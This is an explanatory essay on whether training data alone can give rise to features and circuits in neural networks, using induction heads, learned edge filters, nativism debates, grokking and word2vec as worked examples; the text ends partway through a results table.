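# Whether Training Data Alone Can Supply the Building Blocks of Neural Circuits

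## What are features, circuits and primitive elements?

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers that are adjusted by training on text. Researchers who take trained networks apart find smaller working parts inside them. For example, one part may record which word came just before, and another may continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Usually nobody designs these parts. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The parts could come from the training data, which is the most obvious candidate, or from the network's layout and training procedure, which people choose. People also sometimes write a part in directly. Whether data alone is enough depends on what counts as a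 part, and on what it would mean for a dataset to contain one.

### How a network learns from text

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. The loss at a single position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

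The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on a batch of text, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step thousands of times on fresh text. The procedure has no built-in rules for grammar, names or copying. If a trained network contains a part that copies, the most likely reason is that weights that came closer to copying also predicted the text better.

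Most language models use a design called the transformer. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token at that position. Each layer adds to this list. Attention heads move information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. The numbers the network computes for a given text are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

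### Defining the parts

The vocabulary comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They made three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental unit of a neural network and correspond to directions in its activations, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, whose weights combine simpler line and curve detectors from earlier layers. Circle detectors in later layers use these curve detectors. A car detector responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.

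A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed list of numbers $\phi$, the same length as the list of activations $h$ at some point in the network. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives $\phi \cdot h$, which is large when the property is present and small when it is absent. A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues explained such cases by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis in large language models.

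Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes several usages, including linear directions, nodes in a circuit, and entries in the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (a helper network that breaks activations into many rarely active pieces). Barez and colleagues add a causal condition: turning a feature up or down must change the associated behaviour. This condition matters for any question about where a network's parts come from, because an observer can sometimes read a property from the activations even though the rest of the network never uses it.

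A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components were neurons or directions in Olah and colleagues' work on vision models, but in transformers they are more often whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

A primitive element is a small representation or computation that several circuits can use, such as copying the previous token's identity forward. Olah and colleagues described a related idea, the circuit motif, which is an abstract wiring pattern that recurs in many places. A primitive element is more concrete than a motif because later components can read it and build on it.

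Some of the three claims from 2020 have held up better than others. Barez and colleagues treat describing features as linear directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They find support for weak universality, in which separately trained models learn the same algorithms, but much less for strong universality, in which their internal representations also match.

### The induction circuit on "a b c a b"

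The best-studied circuit in language models continues repeated patterns, so after "a b ... a" it predicts "b". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described it, in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The circuit needs two attention heads, a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces it on the string "a b c a b", where the right continuation is "c".

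The previous-token head acts first. At each position, it copies the identity of the preceding token into that position's residual stream, which then carries information about both the current token and the one before it.

| Position | Own token | What the previous-token head writes there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | nothing (no earlier token) |
| 2 | b | "comes after a" |
| 3 | c | "comes after b" |
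| 4 | a | "comes after c" |
| 5 | b | "comes after a" |

To see what the induction head does with this, one needs to know how attention chooses its targets. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position $t$, and another called a key at each position $t'$ up to and including $t$. The product of query and key determines the weight on each position:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

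where $d$ is the length of the query and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then moves information from the positions in proportion to those weights.

In an induction head, the query carries the current token, but each key carries the token before its own position. At position 5 the query is "b". The key at position 3 is also "b", because the previous-token head wrote "comes after b" there, so nearly all the attention goes to position 3. The earlier "b" at position 2 doesn't match, since its key is "a". The induction head then copies the token at position 3, raising the probability of "c". In the same way, the query "a" at position 4 matched the key at position 2, and the head correctly promoted "b".

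No step depends on what a, b and c mean, or on whether they have appeared next to each other in other text. Elhage and colleagues showed induction heads working on sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

Two kinds of test support the account. In a 12-layer model that Fittschen and colleagues trained on English, removing both previous-token heads cut one induction head's matching attention from 0.70 to 0.01. The other test comes from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose replication appears alongside Olsson, Elhage and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage caused by deleting the head was avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage.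 For the induction head, exact one-token matching avoided about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 points. The textbook description therefore explains nearly all of the previous-token head's effect, but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained. Fuzzier matching between similar tokens may account for part of that quarter.

### The prefix-matching score

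Researchers need a way to find induction heads in a network without reading its weights, and the usual tool is the prefix-matching score. It is the attention a head pays, on repeated random tokens, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. For a sequence of $n$ random tokens that occurs twice in a row,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{n+i,\,i+1}.$$

In "a b c a b" the relevant entries are $A_{4,2}$ and $A_{5,3}$, the two matches traced above. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a sequence of 25 random tokens and averaged over ten such examples. Fittschen and colleagues used 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. In their version, chance is 1/128 (about 0.008) and an untrained model scores about 0.006. They count any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head, but this cut-off is a convention because real heads fall along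 a continuum.

On ordinary prose, a head could attend to words that plausibly come next without matching anything, and using random tokens rules out this explanation. The score measures only prefix matching, but Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to do both prefix matching and copying. In their models above 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but lowered the probability of the token they attended to, so a separate test is needed to show whether a head promotes that token.

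### Do several circuits share the same parts?

The idea of a primitive element assumes reuse, and parts of the induction circuit are reused. In Fittschen and colleagues' English-trained model, two previous-token heads served four induction heads. Both kinds of head also depended on the first layer's MLP, which adds nearly the same vector at every position. The previous-token heads use this constant to attend by position alone. When the experimenters zeroed the MLP's output, the score of the previous-token head they tested fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they restored only the average output, the score returned to 1.00. The circuit fails without this constant vector, though the vector represents no property of the text and few people would have listed it as a building block.

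Comparisons across tasks give broader but coarser evidence. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two circuits in GPT-2, one for working out who received something in a sentence with two names and one for giving the colour of an object from a list. About 78% of the most important attention heads were common to both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared six task circuits in Meta's open model Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components in all six, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads.

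These figures probably overstate reuse. An MLP block contains many features, so two tasks count as sharing the block even if they rely on entirely different ones. Circuits drawn at the level of single neurons are much more specific to a task, but only a small fraction of their neurons recur across examples of the same task, so they do not show that reuse is rare. The previous-token head is better evidence of reuse than either percentage, because researchers know what it computes and which later heads use its output.

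### Three ways a part can reach a network

With implicit encoding, the data contains a regularity that a network with the element predicts better, but no statement of the element itself. Repetitive prose is enough for the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues use the first page of *Harry Potter* as an example, where the name "Dursley" spans several tokens and recurs often. Once induction heads had formed, their model predicted the later tokens of the name much better because it could continue from earlier occurrences, although nothing in the novel explains how to do this. The benefit holds only on average. The model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A table of common word pairs would be a poor substitute for the circuit, since a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens would require 256 million entries, and the table still would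 not show which surname goes with "Mrs" in this particular book.

With explicit encoding, the data states the element directly, as a label, a rule or a worked step. A training text might state the copying rule as "find the last place where the current word occurred, and write the word that came next". Olsson and colleagues write the rule in symbols, so any corpus that includes their paper includes the rule. But a model trained on such a sentence first learns to predict its words, and may or may not also learn to carry out the operation on other text. Worked steps come closer to teaching the operation. For example, the data might include thousands of lines of the form "the current word is b, b came earlier, c stood after it, so the answer is c". But these lines also reward copying in the ordinary way, since the final "c" repeats a token from a few words before. Explicit data often contains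 implicit encoding too, so it is hard to tell whether the network learned from the stated rule.

Hand-coding means a person writes the element into the program, the architecture or the weights. Olah and colleagues set every weight of a visual curve detector by hand, and it responded much like the learned one. Fittschen and colleagues have since built the whole induction circuit into the weights of a language model. The data contributes nothing to a hand-coded element, although later training may keep, change or gradually remove it.

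### What the data contains and what a learner extracts

A network may not learn a regularity even when its training text contains it, as the induction circuit shows. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers of different depths. A model with no attention layers has access only to the current token, so at best it can reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds patterns in which an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the current one. Induction heads appeared only with two layers.

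Olsson and colleagues then followed models of different depths through training, almost all of them on the same tokens in the same order. The deeper models formed induction heads, but the one-layer model never did, even though its training data contained the repetitions too. More text would not have helped, because a single head compares the token at one position with the token at another, and in a one-layer model neither position yet carries information about what came before it.

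A small change to the architecture put them within reach. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend every key with the key one position back,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. This hands the model the previous-token step and leaves the matching and copying for it to learn. One-layer models with the change became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which plain one-layer models had not managed. The amount of training counts as well. In the standard models induction heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so a run that stopped at one billion would have passed over a great deal of repetition with no induction circuit to show for it.

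A capable learner can also fail to form a circuit when the data gives it no use for one. Fittschen and colleagues' 12-layer design formed the circuit when they trained it on English, but formed no induction heads when they trained it on an artificial language of matching brackets. If a part appears in a trained network, then, that data and that learner were enough together to produce it. If the part is missing, either one could be responsible, and the only way to tell which is to change one while holding the other fixed.

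Even when both are adequate, the data can produce the same computation in every run without determining where in the model it forms. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialised transformer body three times on English, varying the data order, the tokenizer and the initial token embeddings. Induction heads formed in all three runs. They occupied 12 of the model's 144 head positions in total, and no position recurred across runs.

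## Why expect data to do the work once done by hand?

For much of the history of artificial intelligence, people designed the parts of a system by hand. To make a program recognise objects, an engineer first decided what it should look for, such as edges, and then wrote code to find them. Learning from data has also produced filters that detect edges.

### Edge filters, designed and learned

In 1968 Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman, working at Stanford, designed an edge filter that programmers still use. It is a three-by-three grid of numbers:

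$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter's designers chose every number in the grid. A program lays the grid over nine pixels, multiplies each number by the brightness beneath it and adds up the results. If the left and middle columns are dark (brightness 0) and the right column is bright (brightness 1), the total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A uniform patch or a horizontal edge gives 0, so the filter responds to vertical edges.

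Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained edge filters without choosing the numbers. In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996), they took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes and looked for 192 small patterns from which a computer could rebuild any patch. Their model approximates a patch $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ with weights $a_i$, and training minimises

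$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big(I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt patch. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. One possible choice is $S(a_i) = |a_i|$. The patterns start random. The procedure finds good weights for a batch of patches, shifts the patterns slightly to lower $E$, and repeats.

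The resulting patterns were mostly short stripes of light and dark, each with its own position, angle and width. The formula has no term for edges, but photographs are full of contours, and one well-placed stripe can represent what would otherwise take many less suitable patterns. Olshausen and Field also ran the procedure on artificial images made of isolated pixels and on others made of gratings. It recovered the pixels and the gratings, so the content of the patterns came from the images.

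People still supplied the additive model, the number of patterns and the preference for using few of them at a time. That preference was needed to produce striped patterns, because without it many different sets of patterns rebuild the patches equally well.

This dispute already had a biological version. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to lines at particular angles. Chomsky (1980), in *Initial States and Steady States*, suggested that such findings might be the beginnings of a neurological basis for innate structure. The book's editor added that some of these cells respond this way within hours of birth. Olshausen and Field's result shows that the statistics of natural images are enough to produce similar line detectors, given a learner with a suitable preference, though it doesn't show that kittens learn theirs.

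### The argument, and what would refute it

Applied to a primitive element in a neural network, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The data contains a regularity, and predicting it lowers the loss.
2. Some setting of the network's weights represents the element that captures the regularity.
3. Partial versions of the element already lower the loss, so gradient descent can reach the full version in small steps.
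4. Therefore nobody needs to write the element in.

The first premise can hold more or less strongly. If an element matters at a fraction $f$ of positions, and raises the probability of the right token there from $p$ to $q$, it lowers the average loss by $f \ln(q/p)$. For example, an element that matters at one position in a hundred and raises the probability from 10% to 80% lowers the average loss by about 0.02. The premise fails if a network without the element could predict just as well. That may be why training on the bracket language in Fittschen and colleagues' experiment produced no induction heads.

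Refuting the second premise requires showing that no setting of the weights can implement the circuit, as is the case for the induction circuit in a plain one-layer transformer.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. Suppose the data consists of strings of 20 random bits, and the answer is whether five particular bits contain an odd number of ones. A network that tracks four of the five does no better than chance, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are 15,504 ways to choose five bits from 20, and getting closer to the right choice barely reduces the error. Barak, Edelman and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary networks learn small problems of this kind, helped by a faint signal in the gradient. But the number of training steps grows steeply with the number of relevant bits, roughly as $n^k$ for $k$ bits out of $n$.

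Text seems easier to learn from, because part of a circuit can improve predictions before the whole circuit exists. A previous-token head is useful before any induction head exists, because the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone. A head that matches and copies correctly only some of the time also improves some predictions. Theorems on learning in stages make this idea precise for simple tasks.

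The conclusion says only that nobody *needs* to write the element in. Writing it in might still be quicker or more reliable.

### Can learning add anything new?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that learning can't increase what a system can express. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he took learning to mean forming hypotheses and testing them against experience. To acquire a new concept, a learner would then need a hypothesis about it. If the learner can build that hypothesis from concepts it already has, its expressive power hasn't grown, and if it can't, it has no hypothesis to test. Fodor concluded that any expressive power a mind can have must be innate.

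Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, point out that the reasoning also applies to neural networks. The architecture fixes the possible settings of the weights before training begins, and training only selects among them. *Fodor on Concepts* (2013), which defends the argument, sums up its core as "no induction without a hypothesis space". This is correct for networks, which is why the second premise is there.

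A network that could come to have an element doesn't necessarily have it already. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, distinguishes two meanings of "having a hypothesis". A learner's latent hypothesis space contains everything it could represent, while its explicit space contains only what it is currently representing and evaluating. Perfors compares the latent space to the documents that a typewriter with endless paper could produce. These include *The Tempest* but not a Vermeer painting, and nobody can read or edit the play until somebody types it. Learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one, and in that sense Fodor's point is "true but trivial".

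Perfors goes on to show why it makes no sense to ask for more than this. Suppose a learner could add a hypothesis to its latent space. Any rule for doing so would define a larger space of possible additions, and that space would be just as built in as the first. The only alternative would be for hypotheses to appear at random, with no process behind them, which hardly anyone would call learning.

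Gradient descent also fits Fodor's picture of a learner badly because it doesn't work by forming a hypothesis, such as "copy the token that followed the earlier match", and then testing it. It has one setting of the weights at a time and computes which small changes would lower the loss. An attention head can therefore move gradually towards copying before anything in the network represents copying as such. Training can reach the complete circuit from the initial weights, but the circuit becomes explicit only when the weights implement it.

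Rule and Piantadosi also propose measuring possession in bits. Let $T(c)$ be the information needed to specify a concept $c$, and $R(c)$ the information the learner must still take from its environment in order to represent it. The degree of possession is then

$$T(c) - R(c).$$

The paper illustrates this with word processors that can all produce the same texts but possess different amounts of *The Hobbit*, which it puts at about 587,000 bits. A program with only an ordinary keyboard possesses almost none of the book, because the typist has to supply all of it. A program that also has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, needs only 57 bits from the typist to put the chapters in order. One with a button for each of the roughly 4,850 sentences needs about 52,400 bits (the paper gives 36,316 because it uses a natural logarithm), so it possesses about 91% of the book.

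This changes the question from whether an element is built in to how much of it is. The key-blending change to Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models is a bit like adding chapter buttons, since it left less for the data to determine. Quantifying $T$ and $R$ would be much harder for a circuit than for a book.

### Learning a library from listed primitives

A learner with limited resources can become able to express more in practice, even if what it can express in principle stays the same. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form an idea that takes six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can express the six-symbol idea with the two names.

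*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a program-writing system of the same name. People give it starting primitives and a set of tasks, each with example inputs and correct outputs. It then cycles through three stages. First it searches for short programs that solve the tasks. Next it looks for fragments that recur across those programs and adds each useful one to its library as a named function. Finally it trains a neural network to predict which library functions a new task will need, using both past solutions and tasks generated by running random programs. The next search starts from the larger library, so a solution that was once too long to find may now take only a few steps.

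In one experiment with lists of numbers, DreamCoder built functions for filtering a list and finding its maximum, then used them in a function that finds the $n$th largest element. With that function, sorting a list takes only a short program. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search using only the starting primitives would have needed more than $10^{72}$ years to find an equivalent program. In a harder experiment, they gave DreamCoder little more than the basic operations of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a way to define recursive functions. After about five days on 64 processors, it had rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, including operations that apply a function to every item of a list or combine all the items into one value.

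DreamCoder falls between hand-coding and learning from data alone. People wrote the first primitives, chose tasks with shared structure and designed the step that turns repeated fragments into functions, but the system built the function for the $n$th largest element itself. It also has advantages that a language model lacks, because its library is an explicit list and its programs come in separate pieces that it can name and reuse. If a transformer forms reusable parts, it does so without any instruction to look for them.

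### When the data seems too thin

Fodor's argument would apply no matter how much data there was, whereas the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about the data itself. Children hear pairs such as "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?". These pairs fit both a rule that moves the leftmost "is" to the front and a rule that moves the "is" that follows the subject. The two rules give different questions for "The man who is tall is sad". The leftmost rule gives "Is the man who tall is sad?", and the subject rule gives "Is the man who is tall sad?".

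Chomsky argues that a neutral observer would try the leftmost rule first, because it needs only the order of the words, whereas the subject rule needs the abstract idea of a noun phrase. Yet children, on this account, never make the mistakes the leftmost rule would produce. A person could also hear a vast amount of speech without meeting a sentence that decides between the rules. The preference for the subject rule must therefore come from the child's initial state.

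Papert (1980), in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, a contribution to the same debate, replies that this underestimates what learning can do. The example is the perceptron, an early learning machine that looks at an image through many local detectors, each of which sees only a tiny region. The machine takes a weighted sum of their outputs, compares it with a threshold, and adjusts the weights when it gets the answer wrong. It seems obvious that such a machine couldn't count separate black shapes, since no detector sees a whole shape. But it can. For shapes without holes drawn on a square grid, a theorem going back to Euler gives

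$$\text{shapes} = \text{black squares} - \text{adjacent pairs} + \text{two-by-two blocks}.$$

An L made of three squares gives 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, and a two-by-two block gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. Every term is a count of local patterns, so the perceptron only has to learn the right weights.

Someone who studied the machine's wiring without knowing the theorem would see nothing resembling number. Papert concludes that even with a complete wiring diagram, it is unclear whether to call number innate in the machine, and that the useful work is finding the simpler precursors from which an ability grows. The two heads of the induction circuit are good examples of such precursors.

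Papert's example shows that a learner's limits are easy to misjudge, but it doesn't explain how a child would learn the subject rule. A more direct reply is that the rest of the language contains indirect evidence. Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier tested this in *The Learnability of Abstract Syntactic Principles* (2011). They gave a statistical learner recorded speech to a child, with none of the deciding questions in it, and had it select between grammars with and without nested phrases. It selected nested phrases because they balanced simplicity and fit to the recorded sentences better. The learner could represent both kinds of grammar from the start, so the second premise held by design.

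Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, in *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023), trained transformers and an older type of network on transcripts of speech to children. Both kinds learned a good deal about which words go together, but on the deciding questions they behaved more as the leftmost rule predicts. Today's large language models form these questions correctly, after reading far more text than any child hears, including many sentences that show which rule is right. Their success shows that data can supply the rule to a general learner, but it doesn't refute Chomsky's claim about children, which depends on how little they hear.

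In *Initial States and Steady States*, Chomsky objects to general learning mechanisms mostly because nobody had specified one precisely enough to refute, and commends Patrick Suppes for proposing a model clear enough to be proved wrong. A transformer is specified in every detail, so it allows something like the test Chomsky had asked for.

### How much should people build in?

The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a third kind of case for innate structure, based on how networks fail outside their training data. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discusses a simple network trained to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see a few such examples and are then given 1111 answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. Each output unit learns through its own weights, and the last unit has only learned to produce 0. Marcus attributes the failure to a lack of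 operations over variables, meaning rules such as "output = input" that apply to any input.

The induction circuit is a strong reply to Marcus, since it continues repeated sequences of random tokens that never appeared together in training, using the same weights whichever token it copies. But it doesn't completely refute him, for two reasons. The individual tokens in such tests usually did appear in training, so the circuit has not been shown to copy a symbol the network never learned to output. And the attention mechanism, which people designed, already moves whatever a position contains through shared weights, which Marcus could fairly describe as a built-in operation over variables.

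Marcus's later essay *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposes building in much more, including representations of objects, sets, places, paths and causality. It also argues that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, was less of a blank slate than it seemed, because its designers had supplied the method for searching through possible moves. The transformer arguably builds in one item on Marcus's list and leaves objects, causality and most of the others to training.

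Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes nearly the opposite view of that list. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers tend to work as if the amount available were constant, which makes human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a longer period, methods that can use more computation overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton also says that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, are too complex to build in, and that people should supply only general methods for discovering such complexity.

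In the essay, Sutton does not claim that data is all a system needs, though it is often cited as if he did. One of his main examples is computer chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which is not a form of learning from data. He also accepts that human knowledge can help in the short term. On vision, he observes that modern networks dropped hand-designed edge detectors but kept convolution, a human design in which the same filter runs over every part of an image. The historical pattern is also rather indirect evidence for the numbered argument. It gives a reason to expect that learned parts will eventually beat designed ones, but it does not show that gradient descent can reach any particular part.

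### Why training would find the element and not something else

The numbered argument doesn't establish which solution a network will learn when two predict the training data equally well. A recent version tries to fill this gap by treating deep learning as program synthesis, the search for a program that fits a set of examples. It draws on an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which considers every program that reproduces the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry that out in full. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similarly simple programs, built from reusable pieces, with a feasible amount of computation. A copying circuit would then form because it replaces a huge number of stored cases with one short procedure.

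Work on modular addition provides the cleanest example. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It saw about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right and did badly on the others, and only much later did it learn to answer those too. By then its weights contained an algorithm. It represented each number as an angle on a circle, combined the angles of $a$ and $b$, and scored each possible answer $c$ by a sum of terms like

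$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct. The training data consisted only of sums and their answers, with no angles or cosines anywhere.

The stored answers and the algorithm both fitted the training pairs, so better predictions on those pairs can't explain the change from one to the other. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that the experimenters had added, drove the change. It played a similar role to Olshausen and Field's penalty on using many patterns. The argument must therefore also assume that the learner favours the element over rivals that fit the data equally well. Such a penalty is less necessary when a language model sees most of its text only once, because each batch is largely new and memorising earlier passages does little to lower the loss on it.

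The structure in the data matters as well. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained some image networks on correctly labelled photographs and others on the same photographs with random labels. Both groups fitted their training labels almost perfectly. Although the architecture and training procedure were the same, only the networks trained on correct labels predicted well on new images. The random labels followed no simpler rule, so the networks could only memorise them.

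The program-synthesis view is still incomplete as a general theory of deep learning. Programs are made of discrete steps, whereas weights vary continuously, and researchers have no agreed way to tell where one program becomes another along a smooth path between two networks. They have also fully reverse-engineered few networks outside small, artificial tasks, so cases as clear as modular addition may be unusual.

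Gradient descent can also fail to find a function that is simple and would greatly lower the loss. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs, under standard assumptions, no efficient procedure can tell from random ones. A large enough network could hold such a function in its weights, and its loss would then be much lower. But if gradient descent could find the function from examples in a reasonable time, it would break the cryptography, so the third premise fails here even though the first two hold.

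## How do word statistics become features?

Word vectors are useful for studying how features arise from text because the models that produce them are simple enough to solve with algebra. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long, that represents one word. The models learn only from which words appear near each other, so researchers can use counts of how often words appear together to calculate which directions training will find, and in what order. Some of the same directions also appear in large language models.

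### From counts to vectors

The raw material is a count of pairs. A program moves a window along the text, perhaps 16 words to either side of the current one, and records every pair of words that falls inside it. Raw counts mostly reflect how common each word is, since "the" appears near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

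$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log_2\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot N}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

Here # stands for a count and $N$ is the total number of pairs. Suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs, of which 100 contain "ski", 50 contain "snow" and 10 contain both. By chance, the two words would appear together in 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 pairs. They appear together 20 times as often as that, so their PMI is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. A PMI of zero means two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they do so less often.

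Doing this for every pair of words gives a large table with one row and one column per word. Factorising the table means finding a short vector for each word so that the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$ of any two words' vectors roughly equals the table's value for that pair. An invented table of four words shows how this can create a feature.

| | ski | snow | beach | surf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ski** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
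| **snow** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **beach** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **surf** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

One number per word is enough to reproduce this table. If "ski" and "snow" get 1 and "beach" and "surf" get −1, multiplying the row word's number by the column word's number gives each of the 16 entries. The numbers also separate winter words from summer words, although no entry in the table refers to a season.

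Real tables need more directions. Each direction has a pattern $v_k$, with one number for every word, and an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Word $i$ gets the coordinate $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k(i)$ along direction $k$. Keeping only the directions with the largest eigenvalues gives a compressed version of the table. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) reports that a close approximation needs about 300 dimensions, far fewer than the number of words in the dictionary.

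The best-known program for making word vectors, word2vec (2013), never builds such a table. It reads through the text and adjusts the vectors so that their product is high for pairs that really occur together and low for pairs drawn at random. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that it ends up factorising a table of PMI values anyway. With "ski" and "snow", and one random pair drawn for each real one, training sees the two words together 10 times in real pairs and on average 0.5 times in random pairs. It therefore looks for the product $x$ that maximises

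$$10\,\ln\sigma(x) + 0.5\,\ln\sigma(-x), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The maximum is where $e^x = 10/0.5 = 20$, so $x = \ln 20$, which is the PMI in different units. Drawing $k$ random pairs for each real pair lowers every entry in the table by $\ln k$.

The proof assumes vectors long enough to match every entry exactly, but in practice they are much too short. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared trained word2vec vectors with the closest linear equivalents computed from PMI and found a correlation of only about 0.55 for many words. A full theory also has to explain which approximation training produces when the vectors are short.

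### What training learns first

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked this out for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler formula that matches it when the vectors are small, and chose the weights on word pairs so that every entry in the table counts equally. Training then amounts to factorising the table

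$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ is how often word $i$ occurs at all. For "ski" and "snow" the entry is 19/10.5, or about 1.8. This quantity behaves much like PMI for ordinary pairs but always stays between −2 and 2, whereas PMI falls to minus infinity for words that never meet.

If the vectors start out small and random, training learns the directions of this table one at a time. The strength of direction $k$ stays near its starting value $s_k^2$ for a while, then rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at $\lambda_k$. The rise comes at about

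$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2},$$

so a direction with half the eigenvalue takes roughly twice as long to appear. The loss falls in steps, one for each new direction, until the vectors have no dimensions left. A longer vector, or a longer training run, keeps more of the directions but doesn't change what they are.

In two billion words of Wikipedia, the leading directions corresponded to broad topics. The words closest to the first direction were names from biographies, such as "Jones" and "Scott". The second direction corresponded to government, the third to geography, and about the tenth to the military. By the hundredth, the closest words had no obvious theme.

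Karkada and colleagues also tested the vectors, using 200 numbers per word, on analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"

| How the vectors were made | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained step by step | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of $M$ | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

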